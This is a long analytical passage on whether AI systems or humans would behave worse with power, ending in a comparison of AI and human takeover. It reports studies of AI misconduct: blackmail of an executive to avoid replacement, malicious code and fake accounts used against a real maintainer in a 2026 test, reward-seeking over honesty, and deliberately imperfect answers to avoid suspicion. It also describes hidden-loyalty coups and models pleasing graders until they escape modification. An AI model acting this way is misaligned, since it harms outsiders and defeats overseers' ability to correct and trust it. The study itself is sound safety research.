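*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explored where such competition might lead. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Most people would object to being the copy, but some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, since an almost identical copy would carry on their life. Shulman expected groups of copies who felt this way to outcompete more self-concerned emulations. He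 called these groups superorganisms because their members, like ants, would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

A society of superorganisms could be very dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attackers. Those losses would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and might consider the war worthwhile. Fear of death helps restrain human governments, and emulations could lose that fear without anyone editing their brains.

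The same technique could also prevent value drift. A government could test an emulation thoroughly, save it, staff an entire police force with copies, and replace each one with a fresh copy before its values could change. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent. The outcome would depend on which values the government chose to preserve. Rival countries could also use joint teams of copies to check that nobody was breaking a treaty.

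Shulman relates this to two dangers Bostrom identified. In one, an emulation with bad values takes over the world. In the other, nobody is in control, and competition gradually removes happiness, humour and even consciousness from the population because minds without them work more cheaply. Superorganisms would increase the first danger but might reduce the second by making competition easier to limit. Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, while humans still have strong influence over them.

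Hanson was sceptical, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful organisations tend to achieve shared values and loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one, and that groups can coordinate without having the same values. He has a point about organisations of different people, but copies of one person would start out agreeing about nearly everything, so past experience may be a poor guide to how large a group of them could become before it split.

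The timing of emulation may affect the danger as much as who goes first. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They were less sure, but thought it might also be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, since more people would then become emulations at the start. They considered computer security very important too, because emulations would be more likely to destabilise international politics if hackers could easily steal computing time. Since 2014, computers have become much faster while human emulation has remained a distant prospect, so the gradual start they hoped for has become less likely.

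## Do machines behave better than people?

Vinge thought that a machine built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person, because it would not have evolved greed, cruelty or a taste for dominance. Yudkowsky has long argued something similar. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described selfishness as an evolved trait and defined a "Friendly" AI by how it acts, so its makers would not necessarily have to copy human instincts for friendship. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he wrote that power could no more corrupt such a machine than make it "bleed red blood". In his view, power corrupts humans because evolution gave them particular brain circuits, which, like blood vessels, would not turn up in a computer program by accident.

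Yudkowsky thought humans need flat rules against doing wrong for good ends because their judgement is biased, so machines with unbiased judgement would not need the same rules. Suppose a Friendly AI could save five people only by pushing one person in front of a train, and judged this best even after considering how people would react. Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to find a better option, but if there were none, he would not take the push as a sign that something had gone wrong. He also imagined minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the harm of anything that benefited themselves. They would need a rule to be more selfish, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen.

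If a machine pushed somebody to their death, bystanders would have to decide whether it had acted wisely or malfunctioned. People might find an incorruptible machine just as hard to check as an enhanced elite.

### Other sources of bad conduct

Yudkowsky's claim is about a well-designed AI, and MIRI thinks nobody yet knows how to design one. The claim also fits some machines better than others. A love of dominance would be odd in a machine whose motives programmers had written line by line. But nobody writes the motives of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it by humans, then adjust it by rewarding outputs that score well.

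Human writing contains threats, flattery, war propaganda and a great deal of advice on getting ahead. To predict what a jealous husband in a novel will do next, a network needs something that works like an understanding of jealousy. The network can then produce jealous behaviour if its situation calls for it, though this doesn't make it jealous. It can produce kind behaviour in the same way, so learning from people could pass on their virtues as well as their vices. Because it learns from people, a language model doesn't quite fit Vinge's idea of a creature without human ancestry.

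Rewards can also teach bad conduct that nobody intended. If a model can pass a programming test by cheating, and the scoring system doesn't detect it, training will strengthen the cheating. Evolution similarly favored whatever left more descendants. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues built a test from 134 text adventure games and found that agents trained to score points tended to seek power and harm other characters. Telling language models to behave morally reduced the harm.

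Finally, power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without enjoying it. Suppose that one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a hall from which nine others are reachable. If a machine's goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, it will choose the hall with a probability of

9 ÷ 10 = 90 per cent

Money, computing power and not being switched off are like the hall, because they keep options open. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result for idealised agents. Their proofs average over many possible goals and assume perfect planning, whereas developers try to train particular goals into imperfect planners. The proofs therefore don't show how likely any actual model is to seek power, but models have sometimes done so in tests. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, put models in charge of email at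 an imaginary firm and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

A machine with no vices might also have no compassion. In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which somebody asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The AI kills people without malice, because they are in the way, like farmland that an enhanced elite might build over. Yudkowsky replied that the example shocks us only because we can tell that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood such judgements might not need special restrictions. His reply assumes that a machine that understands something is harmful will avoid it, which recent experiments give some reason to doubt.

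### Generosity when nothing is at stake

Researchers have given language models many of the games they use to test people. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT versions based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. When the chatbots chose differently from a typical person, they were usually more generous and cooperative. They acted roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's earnings.

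A player who really had this aim would be very safe to deal with. In the prisoner's dilemma that Proto and colleagues used, two cooperators average 48 points, a cooperator and a defector average (50 + 12) ÷ 2 = 31, and two defectors average 25. Cooperating therefore raises the pair's average whatever the other player does, so this player would cooperate even with people who could never retaliate. The clever students in that experiment had no selfish reason to do that.

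Models have behaved less well in other experiments. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. The same year, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared two OpenAI models in a game where players could keep their points or share them with the group. GPT-4o shared in 96 per cent of games, but o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, shared in only 20 per cent. The extra reasoning seems to have made o1 better at working out that it would end up with more points by keeping its own. This is only one comparison, but the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect the result, since better reasoning does not necessarily make an agent kinder.

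These results are hard to compare with human conduct because the models had nothing to lose. A student who gives away $10 goes home with $10 less, whereas a model only writes that it is giving away $10. Its training text probably also included many articles about these games, along with the view that sharing is good. The model's choice is therefore more like a person's answer to a survey question about generosity than like a donation, and the ethics professors' admirable survey answers did not mean they behaved better.

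How people behave also depends on whether the other player is a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to be more selfish when computers are among the players and can often exploit the computers. It also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. So even if machines treated people better than people treat one another, people might respond by treating the machines worse.

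### Compassionate words

People can find a machine's written replies more compassionate than a person's. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024. In all four experiments, participants on average rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate and chose them more often as the better response.

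The experiments compared the machine with capable people. For the first two, ten people wrote replies and a panel picked the five best writers. For the other two, the human replies came from five volunteers at a crisis helpline in Toronto. Knowing which replies came from a machine did not reverse the result. In the last experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that the machine's advantage came partly from replies that seemed more responsive, meaning that they conveyed more understanding, validation and care.

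*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, found eight studies that measured empathy in medical advice. In seven of them, the machines' replies were generally at least as empathetic as the doctors', and the eighth found no significant difference. In the most striking study, clinicians rated answers to 195 questions from an online forum without knowing who had written them. They rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'.

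These studies usefully measure how compassionate written replies seem, but that isn't the same as caring. The doctors on the forum were answering strangers, probably in a hurry, and ChatGPT's answers were considerably longer. The helpline volunteers had trained to comfort people over the telephone, not in writing. Most of the ratings came from onlookers rather than the people in distress. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite another study in which the recipients rated how well they felt heard. They rated AI replies higher, unless they believed a machine had written them.

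Listening compassionately to someone's troubles takes time and can be exhausting, and people sometimes avoid feeling empathy for that reason. A model doesn't get tired, so its thousandth reply can be as patient as its first. That is an advantage for someone who is lonely at three in the morning. But when people trust a compassionate friend with power over them, it is usually because the friend has made sacrifices for them. A model sacrifices nothing when it writes a warm letter, so the letter doesn't show how the model would act if helping required a sacrifice.

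### Carrying out dishonest orders

Machines behaved much worse than people in an experiment on obedience. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the main experiment, 390 people wrote instructions telling somebody else how to report the rolls, and 975 other people and several language models then carried them out.

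When told to be honest, people and machines almost always obeyed. They differed when told to cheat as much as possible. Many of the human agents refused and reported the true numbers, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tax. People had to declare their earnings and give 35 per cent to the Red Cross, so anyone who hid income was taking money from the charity. The machines obeyed instructions to cheat less often than before but still more often than people did. Across both tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, and machines roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

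The machines cheated even though they had nothing to gain by it and nothing to lose by refusing, so their lack of a stake doesn't excuse them. They weren't acting out of greed, because all the proceeds went to someone else, and they behaved more like employees who very readily do what they are asked.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little except with GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's message. This is discouraging, because a user who wants to cheat will not add one. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may well refuse more often.

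Machines may also make their users less honest. When people reported their dice rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When people instead set a dial telling a simple program how far to favour profit over accuracy, they could profit from a lie without stating it, and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

The experiment matters here because an enhanced elite could use machines to replace human helpers who might refuse. If 20 helpers decided independently and each was 95 per cent likely to obey, which is near the top of the range for machines, all 20 would obey about 36 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, near the top of the range for people, the chance would be about one in 90 million.

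The estimate for people is far too optimistic, because turning down a few cents is easier than disobeying a superior officer. Most of the German policemen at Józefów kept shooting. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people continued to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

The estimate for machines may also mislead, because copies of one model don't decide independently. If one copy follows an order, the others probably will too. A random group of two hundred people would contain a few very dishonest ones and many more who might object to them, whereas two hundred copies of the same model would be nearly all good or nearly all bad. That would be excellent if the developers had got the model right, but if they hadn't, few if any copies would refuse a harmful order.

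### The test in July 2026

The machines in these experiments did as their users asked, but in July 2026 a model did something nobody had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models could attack computer systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

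Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, but Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

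The model had no grudge against the maintainer and no evolved taste for deceiving people. Deception was simply a way to finish the task.

The model may have made an honest mistake, since its reasoning described its targets as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation with no internet connection. They resumed the task just before the attack and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

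So the model could recognise the harm and proceed regardless. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked even when they said that an attack would harm real people. This is a problem for the hope that understanding human judgements would be enough to make a machine friendly. The models' behaviour also resembles that of the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but ate it anyway.

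The model's excuses were also suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants also write those instructions. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

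Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. It resembles the self-deception of Yudkowsky's sincere reformer. Evolved instincts can't explain it in a model, but training that rewards finished tasks may have produced a similar habit, or the model may have picked it up from human writing. The investigators didn't know enough about its training to say which. The case suggests that a machine can acquire a human failing without evolving, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about a well-designed AI.

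The investigators also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
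| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring. It held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model that reasons the same way might attack. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each new version.

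Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, which may mean the company fixed much of the problem. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model concluded in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

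Incidents this bad seem to be rare in ordinary testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models at work. The search found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and no other incidents as serious. In all four, the evaluators had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, so it had a much better excuse than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. But most of the records involved no opportunity to attack anyone, so the search is weak evidence of what the models would do if they had one.

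Nobody gave human hackers the same task under the same conditions, so we can't conclude that machines behave worse than people. A human security tester who attacked a stranger's project could go to prison, which deters even testers who don't care about the stranger. When business students in the Swiss experiments had the most power and no fear of punishment, 78 per cent of them took money from their followers. But taking a few dollars in a game is far less serious than attacking a stranger's software, so this is only a rough comparison.

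### Pleasing the grader

A model may also behave well for the wrong reason. During training, an automated grader scores its outputs. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it learned.

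In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether a model follows its developers' wishes or seeks reward from its grader. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers' wishes, and break it more often if the model seeks the grader's reward.

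The researchers tried this on an early version and a late version from the same training run. The share of promises broken was as follows:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training of this kind had made the model much more sensitive to what the grader appeared to reward. Without any invented documents, the version from late in training broke the promise nearly as often as it did when the grader appeared to reward finishing. Across 14 programming tests, the model also generally became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, though the size of the increase varied by test.

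These versions of o3 were trained for ability, without safety training, so they were not the model that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably solve the problem, because a model that pursues high scores can learn to score well on safety tests too. They cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

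People also do this. An employee may be charming to customers only while the manager is in the room, and Zhu and colleagues found signs of the same behavior among powerful people. But a large part of a model's training resembles being graded by one manager, whereas a person's upbringing has other influences too.

Reward-seeking also makes the earlier favorable results harder to interpret. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and raters like warm replies and generous choices. GPT-4's compassion might therefore reflect a general tendency to treat people well, or a narrower tendency to write what raters approve of. The two tendencies would lead to different behavior when helping someone meant displeasing the person rating the response.

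### Would power change a machine?

The most useful test for this debate would be to give a model power and check whether it then treated people worse. In some ways, this should be easier than testing people. Researchers could give one of two identical copies control over more money or more workers, then offer both the same chance to exploit a particular person. Bendahan and colleagues wanted to run this kind of test on students, but no two students start out identical, and nobody can repeat the experiment a thousand times on the same student without the student remembering earlier attempts.

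It is hard to test how a model would use real power, because giving it actual control over people's lives would be reckless and it may recognise pretend power as a test. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they simply told models what a grader wanted. One model treated the information as a trap and chose the answer it thought would look better.

For now, the other experiments offer some indirect evidence. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back from attacks because of practical obstacles, and having power largely means facing fewer obstacles. Giving these models more power would probably lead to more attacks even if their aims stayed the same, so power would, in the terms used for human rulers, reveal what they were already like.

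A reward-seeking model could change its conduct more abruptly. Some might please graders only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Once nobody could modify or switch off such a model, it would have no reason to please anyone. Højmark and colleagues raise this as a theoretical possibility, not something they observed. Such a machine could behave impeccably for years, take control, and then behave terribly. Yudkowsky could be right that power had not corrupted it, but the people living under it would be as badly off as if it had.

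## If one of them seized control, which would be worse?

In a takeover, one agent or a small group seizes lasting, unchecked control over the world. A machine might attempt this for itself, or a few people might attempt it with the help of machines. Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) and leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse. Forethought, the research organisation that published the piece, labels it a rough note. Davidson considers an ordinary person who uses AI to win power, but most of his argument also applies to an enhanced elite.

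### Kinder on average

Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and ordinary life still does in small ways, such as when taking credit for a colleague's work can lead to a promotion. Developers can choose what they reward in an AI, watch it constantly during training and monitor much of its thinking. They can also spend far more effort on rewarding kindness than any parent could.

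Davidson described the AIs of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical", about 18 months before Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. He also foresaw a problem with later models, which would learn mostly from automated tasks in programming and research. Such training might make them dislike wasting time or be keen to solve hard problems, and an AI with those drives could use most of the future for things that people consider worthless. He thought it would still care somewhat about people if developers also gave it some training in kindness. An AI counsellor would probably get much more of that training than an AI that ran warehouses.

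In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one reader objected that people also sound more ethical than they act, and that AIs facing the same temptations might behave much as people do. But the reader thought AIs might have better incentives, because a company whose AI misbehaves could lose the trust of all its customers. Similarly, big restaurant chains often treat customers better than small owners do because they have more reputation to lose.

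### Why the average can mislead

Davidson compares the people and AIs that would actually seize power, since neither the average person nor the average AI will take over the world. This makes both look worse. The developers of an AI that seizes power must have failed, at least in part, to make it safe, and a person who seizes power is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous.

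Seizing power may count against an AI more than against a human. We know roughly how much people vary, and most people like friendship, games and being happy. We know much less about what future AIs will want, so even someone who expects them to be kind has to allow for some very bad possibilities. Davidson draws this as two bell curves, a narrow one for humans and a wide one for AIs, with a line marking how bad an agent's values must be before it would seize power.

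Some invented numbers show how much the line can matter. Score everyone's values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose that only agents scoring below −2 seize power. About 2.3 per cent of humans qualify, and people that far down a bell curve are on average 2.37 standard deviations below the mean. For AIs, −2 is only one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16 per cent qualify, and they are on average 1.53 standard deviations below it. The average scores of the rulers are therefore

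humans: 0 − (1 × 2.37) ≈ −2.4

AIs: 1 − (3 × 1.53) ≈ −3.6

The group that is kinder on average supplies the worse rulers. But the order reverses if both groups have a standard deviation of 2:

| Group | Average | Standard deviation | Share below −2 | Average of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
| Humans | 0 | 2 | 16% | −3.1 |
| AIs | 1 | 2 | 7% | −2.9 |

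Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't use the model to tell which takeover would be worse. The spread for humans reflects real differences between people, whereas much of the spread for AIs reflects our ignorance about machines that nobody has built yet. Better tests could reduce that ignorance.

The number of separate agents matters too. Suppose that two hundred enhanced people could each take over the world alone, and that each has a 2.3 per cent chance of being willing to. The chance that none of them is willing is

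0.977²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

Two hundred copies of one AI would be closer to a single draw from the wide curve, with a 16 per cent chance of being bad. But the decent members of the elite might stop the first person who tried to seize control, whereas copies of a bad AI would probably help one another.

### Does seizing power show bad values?

Davidson thinks his own graph is slightly wrong, because willingness to seize power may depend less on how good an agent's aims are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI that wants to cure every disease and judges actions only by their results has an obvious reason to take over. A takeover would mainly show that its developers had failed to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. They might still have given it good aims.

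This objection can go into the model. Suppose that the most ruthless agents seize power, not those with the worst values, and that ruthlessness has a correlation of *r* with bad values. Keep the first pair of curves, and let the most ruthless 2.3 per cent of humans and 16 per cent of AIs take over. Their average scores are

humans: 0 − 2.37*r*

AIs: 1 − 4.58*r*

If *r* is 1, these averages are the same as before. If *r* is below about 0.45, the AIs make better rulers. The correlation might also differ between the two groups. If it were 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the human rulers would average about −1.4 and the AIs about −0.4. This seems to be roughly Davidson's view, since he expects human usurpers to have dark personalities but thinks a disobedient AI could still mean well. I would not put much weight on his claim about AI, because the same developers would use similar methods to teach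 obedience and good values, and whatever spoiled one could easily spoil the other.

We can infer something about a ruler's character from how they took power. One LessWrong reader imagined an AI company that guards its models so badly that someone steals one and uses it to take over. That ruler would be someone able and willing to rob a large company, or even a government. With good security, the people in control would probably be a better group, but an AI that seized power would still have to be willing to scheme against humans.

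People could also give power to a machine, in which case nobody would have selected it for ruthlessness. *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses an AI that rules as a benevolent dictator, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested that AIs with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources. Another LessWrong reader proposed an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. This would avoid the bias towards ruthless machines, but voters would have to judge the guardian by how it behaved before it had power, and it might not hand the power back.

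### Goals nobody intended

Davidson doubts that AIs will have alien goals. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn, so an AI will probably care about things we can recognise. Its moral ideas might still change as it learns more, perhaps as much as people's have changed over the past thousand years, when someone might have said that God was the only good. Davidson thinks critics make too much of this, because human rulers' ideas could change too.

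In the LessWrong discussion, a critic replied that trained networks often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. In one well-known case, a network meant to recognise dangerous skin tumours learned to look for rulers, which doctors tend to place beside suspicious growths in photographs. Another reader pointed out that a ruler is a familiar object, so the case shows that a machine can learn the wrong goal but not that the goal will be alien. The critic accepted this, but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, and admitted having no strong evidence for that.

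The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought Davidson would be right only if alignment turned out to be easy. He expected alignment to become harder as companies relied more on rewarding models for results, as OpenAI had with o1. When Davidson asked whether this would make AI takeover worse or only more likely, Hubinger said it would do both.

His answer matters because a takeover would itself be evidence about which kind of world we live in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over, and 70 per cent of the AIs that do are decent rulers. If it is hard, the chance of takeover is 60 per cent, and only 5 per cent are decent. The chance that an AI which has taken over is decent is then

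(0.05 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) = 10 per cent

Most AI takeovers happen in the hard world, so we should base our picture of them mostly on that world. A simple average of the 70 and the 5 would have given 37.5 per cent.

A more optimistic reader agreed that such training would make things harder, but thought an AI's values would still depend largely on the choice of training data. So far, experiments on versions of o3 without safety training support Hubinger's view, although pleasing a grader is a very human goal.

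One reader of Davidson's note thought its arguments favoured human takeover over AI takeover, despite the title. Another thought most people wrongly compare an AI takeover with the best future humans might create. In this reader's view, anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare it with a typical future under whoever would control an aligned AI. A third reader narrowed the comparison to cases where alignment almost succeeds or only just does, because extra work matters most there, and thought an almost aligned AI would be more likely than most to keep some human values.

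### Would anyone be left alive?

The most serious argument for preferring a human ruler is that an AI would be more likely to kill everyone. The critic who doubted Davidson on alien goals argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, but that many possible goals would lead a powerful machine to kill people as a side effect. Once people have enough food and shelter, much of what they want involves other people. Even a ruler who wants unconditional love, or wants everyone to cower, needs other people to be alive.

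Davidson notes, however, that some people may not mind human extinction in itself, and cites Andrew Critch, who uses "successionism" for views that it might be acceptable for machines to replace us.

Another reader questioned whether history is a good guide to what an all-powerful person would do. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed its cooperation. The reader thought it plausible that he would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anybody with a machine he preferred. Most brutal conquerors have been indifferent to their victims, as a paperclip maximiser would be. A ruler might not miss human company, because AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than the people they replaced.

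The critic still expected most people to want love and admiration from other humans. This is a guess about how rulers would behave, because no ruler has ever had AI companions as an alternative. Some lonely people already find chatbots good company, but a dictator who wants to humiliate his old rivals presumably won't be satisfied with simulations of them.

They also disagreed about whether survival under such a ruler would be much better than extinction. If 5 per cent of humanity lived on without any power, the reader who had mentioned Hitler thought the result would be ethically similar to extinction. The critic thought it was extremely different, because the survivors might one day recover. Even if the regime had only a 1 per cent chance of collapsing or reforming in any decade, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be

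1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Extinct people have no chance.

Other readers noted that human rulers sleep, grow old and can be killed, and that their children may be kinder. These are good reasons to prefer Stalin to a paperclip maximiser today. But a ruler with very advanced AI might have bodyguards that never sleep and might not die of old age. The chance of recovering from their rule could then fall to almost zero.

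One reader thought distance would protect people from a human tyrant. Power-seeking people often have terrible aims for those around them but seldom care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be pleasant even if life near the tyrant was not. Someone else replied that many people have ugly opinions about how strangers should live. A ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might also send machines to turn every reachable star into fuel, leaving no room for anyone else.

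### Cruelty

Some outcomes are worse than extinction, such as being kept alive in pain. Most goals give a machine no lasting reason to make people suffer, even if it would kill them to use their atoms, but a person who hates them may have one. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than machines to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, and this is probably his strongest point against humans. One reader listed other human motives for causing suffering, including envy, religious dogma, curiosity and ideas of justice.

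Althaus and Baumann examined this danger before Davidson did, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Such people could do lasting damage merely by making international conflict worse. With whole brain emulation or very advanced AI, they could also cause human extinction or suffering on an enormous scale. An emulated victim could not escape by dying if the ruler kept a copy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, calls these traits the "dark tetrad" (the dark triad plus sadism). It thinks work on the problem may be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good openings than for its top priorities.

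How much a small chance of extreme cruelty should count depends on how bad it would be. Give extinction a value of 0 and a decent future a value of 1. Suppose that an AI ruler has a 30 per cent chance of producing a decent future and otherwise kills everyone, so its expected value is 0.3. Suppose that a human ruler has a 95 per cent chance of producing a decent future and a 5 per cent chance of producing a horrible one with value *H*. The two are equally good if

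0.95 + 0.05*H* = 0.3, so *H* = −13

The human would be the better choice unless the horrible future was more than 13 times as bad as the decent one was good. If the chance of a horrible future were 10 per cent, that threshold would fall to 6 times, and at 1 per cent it would rise to 69 times. Someone who thinks nothing could be that bad should prefer the human, but someone who thinks centuries of torture for billions of people could easily be that bad should prefer the AI, even though it would probably kill everyone.

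Machines might be cruel too. They learn from writing that is full of revenge, they might threaten to hurt people to achieve their goals, and a mistake in an almost-aligned AI could lead it to keep people alive in misery. Althaus and Baumann have proposed keeping malevolent traits out of the environments in which AIs train, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*. But a machine would have to acquire the enjoyment of others' suffering that some people already have.

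### Taking over with machines for helpers

A usurper could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey sometimes stopped past rulers. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him and to hide this from inspectors, then wait until the army and the civil service relied on them before seizing power. Elections might even continue, with a few people using AI to control who ran and what voters heard about them.

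*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. If such an AI is misaligned, it may take control from humanity. If it is aligned with the people who control it, they gain more power than anyone has ever had. Plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much, so those people could take control themselves.

People who think AI is dangerous often disagree about whether to fear humans or machines. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts recorded opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Eight speakers argued that the danger is human misuse rather than autonomous machines. Seven argued that AI would let those who controlled it monitor or subjugate whole populations, possibly forever. The two dangers can also combine. A human usurper would rely on AI for nearly every observation and decision, and might be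 a figurehead for a machine that kept a human leader only until it had enough power to do without one.

Some people who think an AI takeover would be much worse than a human one reach the uncomfortable conclusion that a human coup could look like an improvement. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it, and a successful human takeover would rule out an AI one. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 20 per cent would then expect to lose a fifth of the future's value without a human coup, but only a tenth with a successful one.

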